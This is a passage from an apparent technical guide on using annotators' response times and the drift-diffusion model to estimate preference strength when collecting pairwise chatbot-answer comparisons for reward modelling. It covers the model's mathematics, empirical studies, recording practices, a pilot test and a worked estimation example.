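6. If the chatbot will learn through DPO, repeat the comparison with DPO and have people judge the resulting answers, matched for length. Add one version fine-tuned on the chosen answers from the close pairs and another fine-tuned on the rejected ones. If they do equally well, the annotators' verdicts on those pairs added nothing.

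7. Compare each set with the random one, giving most weight to the medium and clear bins, where mistakes cost more. If single answers to close pairs do worse than random pairs, drop them and stop collecting them. If the 200 pairs with five answers do better than the 1,000 with one, spend the next budget on repeated answers to fewer close pairs.

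## How the drift-diffusion model links choices and times

To measure preference strength with response times, researchers need a rule that connects the times to the utility difference u, and the standard choice is the drift-diffusion model. It grew out of Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on when to stop collecting data. Psychologists first used it for tasks with a right answer, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Economists have since applied it to preferences, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it for comparisons between chatbot answers.

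### Building the model

An annotator who compares two answers notices evidence piece by piece, such as a clear example that favours the first answer and then a missing step that favours the second. The model adds up this evidence in a running total that starts at zero. The total changes by u per unit of time on average, so it drifts upwards if the annotator prefers the first answer. Random noise also moves the total, with a standard deviation of √t after time t. The annotator chooses the first answer when the total reaches a barrier at a, and the second when it reaches −a.

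The barriers matter because early evidence is unreliable. If u = 0.5 and no barrier stopped the process, the total would have a 31 percent chance of being on the wrong side of zero after one unit of time and a 16 percent chance after four.

The choice probability follows from a symmetry. Take any path that ends at a and flip it upside down, so that it ends at −a. The original path is exp(2au) times as likely as the flipped one, whatever happened along the way. The odds of choosing the first answer are therefore exp(2au) to 1, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula with the barrier in it:

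p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2au)).

For the time, code the choice as +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second, so that the mean choice is 2p − 1. The total always ends at a or −a, so its average at the end is a times the mean choice. It also changes by u per unit of time, so the same average is u times the mean decision time. Setting the two equal gives

u / a = mean choice / mean decision time.

The mean choice equals tanh(au), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The mean decision time is therefore

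(a / u) tanh(au),

which rises towards a maximum of a² as u approaches zero.

For example, suppose two annotators each choose the first answer 73 percent of the time, which gives a mean choice of 0.46. One takes 0.92 units of time on average and the other takes 0.46. Their choices alone show only that au is 0.5 for both. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives u/a, which is 0.5 for the slower annotator and 1 for the faster one. The slower annotator therefore has u = 0.5 and a = 1, and the faster one has u = 0.71 and a = 0.71. The faster annotator has a stronger preference and also requires less evidence before choosing.

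If time is measured in seconds, the barrier a is the square root of the mean decision time on an exact tie, so an annotator who averages four seconds on exact ties has a = 2. Most of the figures below use a = 1, which makes the mean decision time on a tie the unit of time.

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, worked out how the accuracy and decision-time curves relate. When accuracy is 75 percent, at au = 0.55, the mean decision time is still 91 percent of its maximum. It falls to half its maximum only at au = 1.92, about three and a half times as far from the indifference point, where 98 percent of choices go the same way. Choice proportions change most for pairs within one or two just-noticeable differences, while decision times change mostly for pairs that are further apart.

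### What the barrier and non-decision time do

A higher barrier makes people slower and more consistent, because noise is less likely to carry the total to the wrong barrier.

| Barrier a | Preferred option chosen, u = 0.1 | Mean decision time, u = 0.1 | Preferred option chosen, u = 1 | Mean decision time, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.25 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 55% | 1.00 | 88% | 0.76 |
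| 2 | 60% | 3.95 | 98% | 1.93 |

Asking annotators to take more care on close pairs therefore takes much more time and improves their answers little. Doubling the barrier from 1 to 2 quadruples the time spent on a pair at u = 0.1 but raises consistency by only five percentage points.

Response time also depends on the barrier, so a quick answer can reflect either a strong preference or a low barrier. An annotator with a = 1 who strongly prefers one option (u = 2) takes 0.48 units of time on average, while a hastier annotator with a = 0.7 takes 0.49 on an exact tie. A single quick answer can't distinguish the two, but many repeated choices would, because the first annotator is almost perfectly consistent and the second is guessing.

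The barrier matters less within one person because, if it stays the same from pair to pair, dividing every u by a leaves their order and relative size unchanged. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this to train a reward model without knowing the barrier. The model learns each reward divided by a, with the same guarantees. The barrier is a problem when a team compares preference strength between annotators, because someone with a low barrier will seem to have stronger preferences about everything.

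Recorded response times include the time spent reading the options, finding the button and pressing it. The simplest version of the model treats this non-decision time as a constant for each person. Leaving it in makes strong and weak preferences look more similar than they are. For example, if it equals the decision time on a tie, mean choice divided by mean response time is 0.24 for a pair at u = 0.5 and 0.65 for a pair at u = 2. The stronger preference then looks 2.7 times as large instead of four times, though the order is still right. Small errors in correcting for non-decision time have little effect on the training method in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. The method is only second-order sensitive to them, so halving the error cuts its effect to about a quarter.

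### How much information the time adds

Fisher information, the measure used earlier to compare questions, can also show what a response time is worth. Let c be the choice (+1 or −1) and t the decision time. Compared with someone who is indifferent, a person with utility difference u is

exp(uac − u²t/2)

times as likely to give that choice at that time. The logarithm of this is uac − u²t/2. Its slope with respect to u is ac − ut, and the slope of that slope is −t. Fisher information is the average of this last quantity with the sign reversed, so the choice and its time together carry information equal to the mean decision time.

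The choice alone carries information equal to a² times its variance, or 4a²p(1 − p). The table compares the two for a = 1.

| Utility difference u | Preferred option chosen | Information in choice and time | Information in choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.01 |

If the team knows the barrier, recording the response time for a near-tie adds less than 1 percent to the information the choice gives about u. At u = 1 it adds about 80 percent, and at u = 2 a timed answer gives nearly seven times as much information as an untimed one. Response times are therefore least useful for near-ties, which are the pairs active selection tends to pick.

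There are two reasons for this. First, decision time in this model doesn't show which option is preferred, because equally strong preferences for either option take the same time on average. Second, mean decision time peaks at an exact tie and is nearly flat around it, so moving from a tie to u = 0.1 shortens it by a third of one percent.

Recording response times also changes which pairs are best for learning a general weight, such as how much an annotator cares about formality. With choices alone, the most informative pair is at u = 1.2. With times as well, pairs become more informative as u increases. If the weight is 1, a pair at u = 1.2 gives 0.44 units of information about the weight from the choice alone and 1.00 from the choice and time together. At u = 3, the figures are 0.09 and 2.99. Near-ties between similar answers give little information with or without times, only 0.01 units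 at u = 0.1.

The contrast is sharper for careful annotators, who have a higher barrier. When the barrier rises from 1 to 2, the information in a choice at u = 1 falls from 0.42 to 0.28, because the annotator now almost always picks the same side. The information in the choice and time together rises from 0.76 to 1.93. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also finds that a higher barrier makes choices more informative only in a narrower band around the indifference point.

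### How noisy one response time is

These figures are averages over many answers, and single response times vary widely. With a = 1, the decision time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82 on an exact tie, and a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.58 at u = 1. If an annotator answers one question of each kind, the tie gets the faster answer 41 percent of the time. Against a pair at u = 2, the tie is still faster 27 percent of the time.

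A researcher would need about 90 decision times, or about 13 choices, to tell a tie from a preference of u = 1 with a 5 percent chance of error either way. A rule such as "treat any answer under five seconds as a strong preference" would therefore mislabel a large share of pairs even if the model were exactly right. Times become useful when a researcher combines many of them into one estimate, such as a weight that applies across thousands of pairs.

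Variation in the non-decision time makes response times even less informative, and for chatbot answers it could be the main problem. Reading two long answers takes much more time than reading two short ones, and some annotators skim. The next table shows how much information the response time adds to the choice when the non-decision time has a standard deviation of 0, 0.2 or 1, again in multiples of the mean decision time on a tie. It assumes that the team uses average response times and knows the average non-decision time.

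| Utility difference u | No variation | Standard deviation 0.2 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The loss is greatest for strong preferences, because their decision times are short and close together. The advantage of extreme pairs also shrinks. The best question about a weight is at about u = 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but between 1.3 and 1.4 with a standard deviation of 1, which is close to the best question without timing.

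If deciding between two equally good chatbot answers takes five seconds and reading time varies by five seconds or more, the last column applies. A team could reduce this variation by showing the answers first and starting the clock when the annotator asks for the response buttons, but annotators would probably decide while reading. Adjusting for the length of the answers is more practical. Short texts and images also cause less of this variation than long answers.

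### Barriers that fall over time

In the basic model, right and wrong answers to the same pair take equally long on average. This follows from the symmetry described at the start of this section, which makes the odds of ending at the barrier for the right answer exp(2au) to 1 however long the path took. But in Duffy and Smith's line experiments, wrong answers took longer.

A barrier that falls during the decision would explain this. If its height at time t is b(t), the odds that an answer given then is correct are exp(2u·b(t)) to 1, so later answers are less reliable. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove that accuracy for a single pair declines with time if and only if the barrier falls.

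They also explain why a sensible person would let it fall. Suppose thinking has a constant cost per unit of time. If someone knows that one option is better by a fixed amount but not which one, a total near zero after a long time is just bad luck, and they should carry on as if they had only started. A constant barrier is best for that person. But people choosing between snacks or chatbot answers don't know in advance how large the difference is. For them, a total that is still near zero after a long time suggests that the options are about equally good, so it is better to pick one and move on. Late in a decision, the best barrier is roughly

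1 / (2k(1/s² + 2t)),

where k is the cost of time and s² is how much the person expects the value of each option to vary. It falls towards zero in proportion to 1/t.

The formula implies that people who expect values to vary a lot should deliberate longer over the same utility difference, so someone would spend more time choosing between two houses than between two lunches that differ equally in value. A team should therefore compare times within one kind of request and not between, say, medical questions and jokes. Annotators with a higher cost of time have lower barriers, which makes them faster and less accurate. A fast answer from someone who is usually slow can still be a good sign, even though fast annotators as a group make more mistakes.

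Falling barriers also change the conclusion about near-ties, because a response time then shows how much weight to give a choice, though still not which option the person prefers. Suppose the barrier starts at 1.5 and drops to 0.5 by the time of the slowest answers. At u = 0.1, the earliest answers favour the better option 57 percent of the time and the slowest 52 percent. Near a tie, the information in a choice made at a known time is the square of the barrier's height at that time, so the earliest answers carry nine times as much information as the slowest. Without the times, a learner has to give every choice the same weight. If half the answers arrived at a height of 1.5 and half at 0.5, choices alone would carry 1.00 units of information about u and timed choices 1.25.

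To use this, a team has to know the shape of the barrier. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, show how to recover it from repeated answers to one pair. At each time, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the preferred option is 2u·b(t), so a plot of these log-odds against time has the same shape as the barrier. The size of u comes from

u² = average of (2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p)) / (2 × mean decision time),

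where p is the chance of choosing the preferred option at each time and the average covers all answers. With p at 73 percent throughout and a mean time of 0.92, this gives u = 0.5, as before. The method breaks down on an exact tie, where the log-odds are zero at every time and reveal nothing about the barrier. It would be more practical to estimate the barrier on moderately clear pairs and assume that it is the same for close ones, as the model does.

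The evidence that barriers fall is suggestive. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki fitted the model to 39 people who had gone without food for three hours and then made 100 choices each between snacks they had already rated. A falling barrier fitted significantly better than a constant one for all but three people, but this analysis assumes that the ratings measure utility exactly. A more direct comparison of the times for right and wrong choices gave weaker evidence. The times differed significantly for only 12 of the 39 people, though all 12 were faster when they were right. The argument from optimal stopping doesn't settle the question either, because the same paper proves that any barrier shape is optimal if the cost of time changes in a particular way during the decision.

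Falling barriers also make the model harder to use. *Time will tell* (2018) notes that no exact formulas exist for them, so researchers have to simulate the model.

### Preferences and starting points that vary

Slow errors can also arise with a constant barrier if the drift changes from one choice to the next. Suppose one of two chatbot answers contains a factual error, and an annotator notices it half the time. With a = 1, the drift u is 2 when they notice it and 0 when they don't. They choose the correct answer 74 percent of the time overall. Their correct choices take 0.66 units on average and their wrong ones take 0.98, because they make nearly all their mistakes when they miss the error, and those choices are slower.

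This variation biases the estimates of preference strength, just as labelling errors do. The average u is 1, but an estimate from the choices alone would again be only 0.53. The ratio of mean choice to mean time gives 0.65, which is closer but still too low, because occasions with a weak preference last longer and so get more weight. The same bias appears when a team pools annotators with different preferences.

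Pooling different pairs has a similar effect on accuracy. Slow answers come disproportionately from close pairs, so they are more often wrong even if the barrier is constant. Fudenberg and colleagues prove this for utility differences that follow a normal distribution centred on zero. A team that finds that slower answers are less accurate across its whole dataset therefore can't conclude that its annotators' barriers fall. It would need repeated answers to the same pair, and even then it would have to rule out a varying drift.

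Some people lean towards one side before they have read anything, so in the model their total starts above or below zero. Suppose an annotator starts halfway to the barrier for the left-hand answer, with a = 1. On an exact tie, they choose the left answer 75 percent of the time. Those choices take 0.58 units of time on average, and choices of the right answer take 1.25. The ratio of mean choice to mean time is 0.67, so the annotator seems to have a clear preference between two equally good answers, and the quick responses make that preference more believable. Showing each answer on the left in half of the comparisons removes the false preference, because the mean choice returns to zero.

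A lean that changes from one question to the next produces fast errors, because the total often starts close to the wrong barrier. Annotators who sometimes guess without reading also produce fast errors. Fast and slow errors can cancel out in an average, so equal average times for right and wrong answers don't prove that the basic model holds.

### Options whose value is uncertain

The basic model does not take into account how well the person knows the options. *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice* (Lee and Usher, 2021) used data from four studies in which people rated snacks, said how sure they were of each rating and then chose between pairs. When people were less sure, they chose the higher-rated snack less often and took longer, even when the difference in ratings was the same.

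Adding more noise to the model when values are uncertain makes choices less consistent, but it also makes them faster, because noise carries the total to a barrier sooner. Raising the barrier makes choices slower but more consistent. Doing both reproduces the pattern for overall certainty, but not the finding that people were faster and more consistent when they were surer about the better snack than about the worse one.

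The version that fitted best divides each option's value by its own uncertainty and uses the difference as the drift:

drift = (value 1 / uncertainty 1) − (value 2 / uncertainty 2).

Lee and Usher estimate that this version best describes about 52 percent of people, compared with 26 percent for the basic model and less for each of the other four. The support is moderate, because when they simulated choices from each of the six models using the real ratings, their method identified the correct model only about half the time, compared with one in six by chance.

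If they are right, the drift is no longer the utility difference. Someone who values two answers equally, but is surer about the first, will tend to choose the first and may do so quickly. The absolute level of the values also matters. With values of 1 and 2 and uncertainties of 1 and 2, the drift is zero. Adding 10 to both values makes it 5 in favour of the first option, whereas the same addition would change nothing in the Bradley-Terry model. This version also explains why people in the snack data chose faster between two snacks they liked than between two they disliked, even when the difference in value was equally large.

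A slow, inconsistent annotator may have a weak preference or may not know the subject. Suppose one annotator values an answer 2 points more than the alternative, with an uncertainty of 4 about each, and another values it 0.5 points more, with an uncertainty of 1 about each. The drift is 0.5 for both. If their barriers are also equal, their choices and decision times will follow identical distributions, and repeating the comparisons won't tell them apart. The team would have to ask the annotators how sure they are about each answer.

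## Checking that response times track preference strength

In the drift-diffusion model, people choose faster when their preference is stronger. Experiments with money and snacks mostly show the same pattern, at least when researchers combine many answers. But the link is weaker in some tasks, and choosing between chatbot answers takes much more reading than choosing between snacks. So a team should check that the link holds for its own annotators before using their response times.

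### Telling apart people who made the same choice

When people all pick the same option, their choices don't show who preferred it more strongly. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether response times do. They offered 61 people a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50, and 44 declined. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent to this bet. If response times reflect preference strength, people who declined slowly should be just above that ratio, and people who declined quickly should be well above it.

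The researchers compared each person's response time on this question with their loss aversion, estimated from all 30 of their choices. Among those who declined, the rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the 17 who accepted, it was 0.41, though with so few people that could be chance. More loss-averse people were faster to decline but slower to accept, as the model predicts. If loss-averse people were just quicker or slower in general, both patterns would not appear.

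In three more experiments, 39 people chose between gambles and sure amounts, 41 chose between $25 now and a larger payment later, and 30 divided money between themselves and a stranger. Konovalov and Krajbich picked 4 to 10 questions on which most people gave the same answer, and ranked the people who gave it by their median response time. The correlation between this ranking and estimates of their preferences from all of their choices was 0.50 for gambles, 0.59 for delayed payments, and 0.50 and 0.84 for two measures of fairness. Each figure comes from only 19 to 26 people, so the differences between the correlations mean little.

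### Estimating preferences from times alone

A response time shows how far someone is from the indifference point but not on which side. A second question can reveal the side. Suppose a person takes five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and a researcher sees the time but not the choice. The researcher then raises the later payment to $50. If the person answers faster, they were already leaning towards waiting, and the change made the choice easier. If they answer more slowly, they were leaning towards the $25.

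With enough questions, response times track preference strength despite the noise. Konovalov and Krajbich fitted the drift-diffusion model to response times without using the choices, and the resulting estimates correlated with estimates from the choices at 0.36 to 0.57. A simpler method did better, at 0.44 to 0.71. It takes the slowest tenth of a person's answers, works out what preference would make someone indifferent on each of those questions, and averages the results. This works because very slow answers occur almost only near the indifference point, although quick ones can occur at any preference strength.

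Response times accounted for only about half of the variation between people in the strongest of these correlations, and a fifth in the weakest. Each estimate also required dozens or hundreds of questions per person. A team that already has the choices has no reason to discard them, but the result shows that slow answers are a usable sign of a near-tie.

### Whether slow answers are less stable

The gamble and delayed-payment experiments asked every question twice, which allows a more direct test. In the delayed-payment experiment, people first took a median of 1.36 seconds on choices they later reversed and 1.17 seconds on choices they repeated. For gambles, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. Reversed choices were still slower after Konovalov and Krajbich accounted for the estimated utility difference, so the times contained information that the estimates had missed. One reason may be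 that the same question can be harder for someone on one occasion than on another.

They also split each person's answers into a faster and a slower half and checked how many agreed with that person's estimated preferences.

| Type of choice | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 89% | 80% |
| Delayed payments | 79% | 71% |
| Dividing money, when ahead | 96% | 90% |
| Dividing money, when behind | 94% | 88% |

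The levels of agreement are somewhat too high, because the researchers estimated the preferences from the same choices. The gaps between the columns are more useful, and they are consistent but modest. Most slow answers still agreed with the person's preferences, so deleting slow answers would discard far more good answers than bad ones.

### Predicting new choices

A stricter test is whether response times help predict choices that were not used in the estimate. Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008), in *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, asked 712 people in three studies to make 27 choices between money now and more money later. They estimated how steeply each group discounted delayed payments, once from the choices and once from the times. Across nine combinations of study and payment size, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.82. The estimates from times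 predicted other people's choices almost as well as the estimates from choices did.

Estimating preferences from response times worked only for groups, because with 27 questions one person's times were too noisy. After the researchers averaged the times for each question and allowed for practice, the closeness of the two payments explained 50 to 61 percent of the remaining variation between questions.

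*Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) tested whether response times help predict individual people's choices. In one experiment, 31 people said whether they would rather eat each of 17 snacks than a reference snack, ten times per snack. The reference was a 3 Musketeers bar, according to *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), which reanalyses the data. Some people said yes all ten times to two different snacks, so their choices couldn't show which they liked more, but a difference in response times could. The same people then chose between pairs of snacks. In this experiment and a second one, a drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and response times predicted the new choices better than a logistic model fitted to choices alone.

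Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used a similar idea for gambles in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*. If someone chooses both A and B over a third gamble, but chooses A much faster, their method predicts that the person will choose A over B. It correctly predicted 76 percent of new choices in one dataset and 72 percent in another, compared with 60 and 59 percent for the best of the standard methods.

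That is a large improvement, but the response times may not account for all of it. Unlike the new method, the standard methods assume a formula for how people value money and risk. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani added a stronger assumption about noise to predict how often people would choose each gamble, the advantage disappeared. A fairer test would compare the same method with and without the times. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also reports that times helped to predict choices about delayed payments, and notes that many older experiments already contain the necessary time stamps.

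### Where the link weakens

The largest test so far had more mixed results. *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?* (Hellmann and Pachur, 2026) combined 14 public datasets covering 1,388 people and 199,157 choices between risky options. Some datasets showed the expected link between preference strength and response speed much more clearly than others, and the drift-diffusion model fitted response times better in those datasets. The model fitted poorly when people accepted or rejected a single gamble or chose between two simple ones, and well when both gambles had several possible prizes.

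Konovalov and Krajbich used a coin flip, a simple gamble of the kind on which the model often did poorly. Their success with it therefore doesn't guarantee success on similar tasks, let alone with chatbot answers. Hellmann and Pachur also found that the model's estimates of people's preferences stayed close to estimates from choices alone (0.73 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), even where the model described response times badly. A team could easily mistake such agreement for proof that response times improved the estimates, when nearly all the information may have come from the choices.

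Studies of text annotation have found the expected pattern, although they measured disagreement between people rather than one person's consistency. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three annotators made each scoring decision about a conversation. Split decisions took almost one standard deviation longer than unanimous ones. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had 300 people compare pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. People spent 338 milliseconds per word on the answers when they disagreed with each other and 315 when they agreed, a difference of only 7 percent.

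Response times can be a much weaker signal of preference strength than that. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people chose between two solutions to a combinatorial problem and took a median of 10.8 seconds, which is closer to the pace of annotation than most laboratory tasks are. People chose faster when the solutions differed more in complexity, but all the measured differences between solutions together explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in response times. Differences between people explained about 60 percent. Even within one person's choices, the solutions explained only about 1 percent of the variation. Complexity is an imperfect stand-in for preference strength, so the true link may have been stronger.

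In some tasks, slower responses can go with stronger preferences. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes research on adult skills tests in which faster answers were more accurate in reading tasks, but slower answers were more accurate in problem solving. Similarly, an annotator who checks the algebra in two mathematical answers will take longer than one who judges them by style, and may end up with a firmer and better-founded preference. The link between response time and preference strength therefore needs to be checked separately for such requests.

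Response times also depend on how hard the options are to compare. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) finds that people are slower and less consistent when a choice involves larger trade-offs, even when the difference in value is the same. In one analysis, choices were inconsistent on about 5 percent of the easiest problems and about 20 percent of the hardest. So an annotator may take a long time to choose between two very different answers even though they care a lot about the result.

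### What else changes response times

A slow answer has many possible causes, so it is hard to infer the cause from the response time. White and Kitchen (2022) call this the reverse-inference problem. Most of the causes leave some trace in the data.

| Influence | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading length | Times rise with the number of words | Time reading separately, and compare pairs of similar length |
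| Individual speed | Some people are faster on every kind of pair | Compare times only within one person |
| Practice | Times drop sharply at first, then gradually | Leave out the first few pairs and adjust for position in the session |
| Fatigue | Late answers are more erratic and people reverse them more often | Keep sessions short and randomize the order |
| Time pressure | Times bunch up below a limit, and close pairs take hardly longer than clear ones | Remove the limit and pay for time instead of output |
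| Distraction | A few times are extremely long, with no activity on the page | Drop the time but keep the choice |
| Fast guesses | The fastest answers to easy pairs are right about half the time | Drop both the time and the choice |
| Extra form fields | Times jump when the form also asks for ratings or a comment | Record the choice before showing the other fields |

Reading time is likely to be the biggest problem for chatbot answers. The requests and answers in de Langis and colleagues' study totaled between 52 and 825 words, which take between 12 seconds and more than three minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In the pooled laboratory data in *Evidence or Confidence*, choices between options of similar value took 0.27 to 0.35 seconds longer than choices between options further apart in value, which is about the time it takes to read one more word. The effect is probably larger in slower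 decisions, but it would have to be many times larger to stand out from differences in reading time.

Subtracting an estimated reading time only partly solves this, because people don't read everything. On average, de Langis and colleagues found, people skipped 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, probably because they stopped reading once they had seen enough. Reading time therefore contains some of the evidence about preference strength, and an adjustment based on an answer's full length will subtract too much when people abandoned the answer early.

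Longer options may slow the decision as well as the reading. In *Information sources and congruency modulate preference based decision making processes*, people who chose between groups of foods became slower and less accurate as the groups got larger. This is a reason to compare response times only between pairs of similar length. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for training reward models, groups pairs by length and compares times only within a group and for the same annotator.

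Individual speed matters even for short tasks. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, the annotators' personal medians ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds, so a four-second answer was slow for some and fast for others. *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving* (2026) found that students' relative speeds were fairly stable within a class, after adjusting for problem difficulty. A personal baseline from a few dozen answers should therefore hold for the rest of a session. The evidence is weaker for long sessions, because the link between speed and learning became less regular as the class went on. Fatigue may be one reason, but the study didn't test for it.

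Practice effects are a particular problem for active selection. Chabris and colleagues found that people took disproportionately long on the first two questions and then sped up at a steady rate. An algorithm that moves towards near-ties makes questions harder as the session goes on, so the slowdown from harder questions can cancel out the speedup from practice. Konovalov and Krajbich left their own adaptive experiment out of several analyses for this reason. Including random pairs at a steady rate throughout the session lets a team measure the practice effect separately.

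A quick answer from someone in a hurry is weaker evidence of a clear preference than an equally quick answer from someone being careful, because time pressure lowers the barrier. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) show this with the drift-diffusion model in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*. But a time limit doesn't necessarily remove the signal. Konovalov and Krajbich found the link between response time and preference strength with limits of 3 and 10 seconds and with no limit. The gap between reversed and repeated choices was about 0.2 seconds under the 3-second limit and almost a second without a limit, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

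### What to record

Boag et al. (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*, stress that the task has to match the model's assumptions. The drift-diffusion model assumes one uninterrupted decision, but a typical annotation form records only when the page opened and when the annotator submitted it. The following set-up comes closer to meeting that assumption.

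1. Record when the request and each answer appear, when the annotator moves from one answer to the other, when they first click a choice, whether they change it, and when they submit. Use the clock in the annotator's browser, because the server's clock adds network delays. Also record when the window loses focus, the number of words in each answer, the side each answer was on and the pair's position in the session.

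2. Separate reading from deciding. Show the request, then one answer, then the other, and let the annotator click to continue. After that, show both answers together with the response buttons. The time until the annotator leaves the second answer is mostly reading, and the time from then until the first click is mostly comparison. Keep both times.

3. Count how often people go back. de Langis and colleagues found that those who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed with other annotators more often, while those who reread at least one part of the text disagreed less often. Total time can't distinguish this indecision from careful checking. The researchers blurred the text and revealed it only under the mouse pointer, which shows what people read. Some participants complained that this slowed them down, so it suits a small pilot better than a full collection, and annotators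 should get extra pay for it.

4. Put every other question on a later screen. That includes ratings, reasons and comments. de Langis and colleagues asked people for their reason only after they had chosen.

5. Keep conditions constant. Give everyone at least two practice pairs, show no countdown, and don't change the pay or the instructions halfway through.

The team needs to set a rule for outliers before looking at the results. Laboratory rules are a poor guide. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* followed Clithero in removing snack choices that took less than 200 milliseconds or more than five standard deviations above the mean. Nobody can read two chatbot answers in 200 milliseconds, or even in two seconds, so the lower limit would exclude almost no guesses. The team can get a better limit by sorting responses to very easy pairs by time and finding the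 point below which people are right only about half the time.

The upper limit fails because a few extreme times can inflate the standard deviation. The longest time in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* was over 24 hours, although the median was 4.1 seconds. If one answer in a thousand takes 24 hours and the rest take about four seconds, the standard deviation is around 45 minutes. The five-standard-deviation rule would then keep times of up to almost four hours, including an answer interrupted by an hour-long lunch. Chabris and colleagues avoided this by subtracting each person's average and dropping the slowest 2 percent of all answers. Subtracting each person's median instead would be safer, because one extreme time barely affects it. Taking logarithms also reduces the weight of long times that remain.

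A long response time with no activity usually means the annotator left, so the recorded time is wrong but the choice may still be valid. A long response time with a lot of scrolling between the answers more likely reflects real hesitation, and removing it would delete the evidence the team wants.

### A pilot test

The test asks whether people are more likely to reverse their slow answers than their fast ones. It needs 2,400 answers.

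1. Have 40 annotators judge 30 pairs each. Make half the pairs close and half clear, and match the two halves for length and type of request. Ask all the questions again at least three days later, with the sides reversed in half of them. Leave out fast guesses and any pair where the annotator's first answer has no usable time.

2. Choose one measure in advance, preferably the comparison time. Take its logarithm, then adjust for the number of words and the position in the session, with a separate baseline for each annotator. Use only the times of the first answers, because memory can speed up the second.

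3. Split each annotator's first answers into a faster and a slower half, and calculate how often people switched in each. Every annotator contributes equally to both halves, so differences in individual speed can't produce a gap.

4. Compare the result with what the model predicts. With a barrier of a = 1, if half the pairs are exact ties and half have a utility difference of u = 2, people should switch on 34 percent of their slower answers and 19 percent of their faster ones. If the clear pairs have only u = 1, the figures are 37 and 34 percent, and a pilot of this size would probably miss the gap. The clear pairs therefore have to be very clear. Variation in reading time will shrink the gap further.

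5. Calculate the margin of error, which will be about 5 percentage points either way. Resampling the annotators, as for the threshold, gives a more exact figure. A true gap of 7 points would show up about four times in five.

6. Check whether the times add anything. Predict the switches from the gap between a reward model's scores, then add the adjusted times. If the prediction doesn't improve on answers that the team held back, the times only repeat what the reward model already shows.

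7. Include a few pairs that are equally obvious but differ in importance, like Whitfill and Slocum's spelling and medical examples. If people decide equally fast on both, the times may still show how consistent a choice is, but not how much it matters.

The team should discard the times as a measure of preference strength if the slower half has a lead of less than 5 points, or if the lead disappears after the adjustment for length. If people reverse their fast answers more often, the cause is usually guessing or requests that reward careful checking, so it is worth first removing more of the guesses and testing those requests separately. If fast answers are still reversed more often, the team should discard the times, because a model that treats speed as strength would give the most weight to the least reliable answers. The time stamps would still be useful for finding guesses and interruptions.

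## Estimating preference strength from choices and times

A team whose response times pass the pilot test can combine them with the choices. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean choice divided by the mean decision time equals u/a, the utility difference divided by the barrier. Several recent methods build on this ratio, but they differ in how they handle noisy times and in whether they need repeated answers to the same pair. All of them treat the answers as coming from one person, or from people with the same preferences and barrier.

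### Dividing choices by times

The simplest method comes from Li and colleagues' *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. It assumes that the utility difference is a weighted sum of the differences between the two options' features, such as how formal or how long they are. For each pair, the researcher divides the sum of the choices (+1 for the first option, −1 for the second) by the sum of the decision times. A linear regression across all the pairs then finds the weights that best fit these ratios.

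Suppose an annotator judges each of two pairs of chatbot answers five times. The first answer is one point more formal than the second in pair A and three points more formal in pair B.

| Pair | Formality difference | Choices | Decision times (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1, +1, −1, +1, +1 | 3, 5, 6, 2, 4 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| B | 3 | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | 2, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

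With one feature and equally many answers per pair, the regression gives

(1 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.50) / (1² + 3²) = 0.165,

so each point of formality adds 0.165 to u/a. The barrier stays unknown, but that doesn't change which option is best.

The times matter most for pair B, because all five choices went the same way, which fits any strong preference. If those five decisions had taken 20 seconds instead of 10, the ratio would fall to 0.25 and the weight to 0.09. A logistic regression on the choices would give the same result in both cases.

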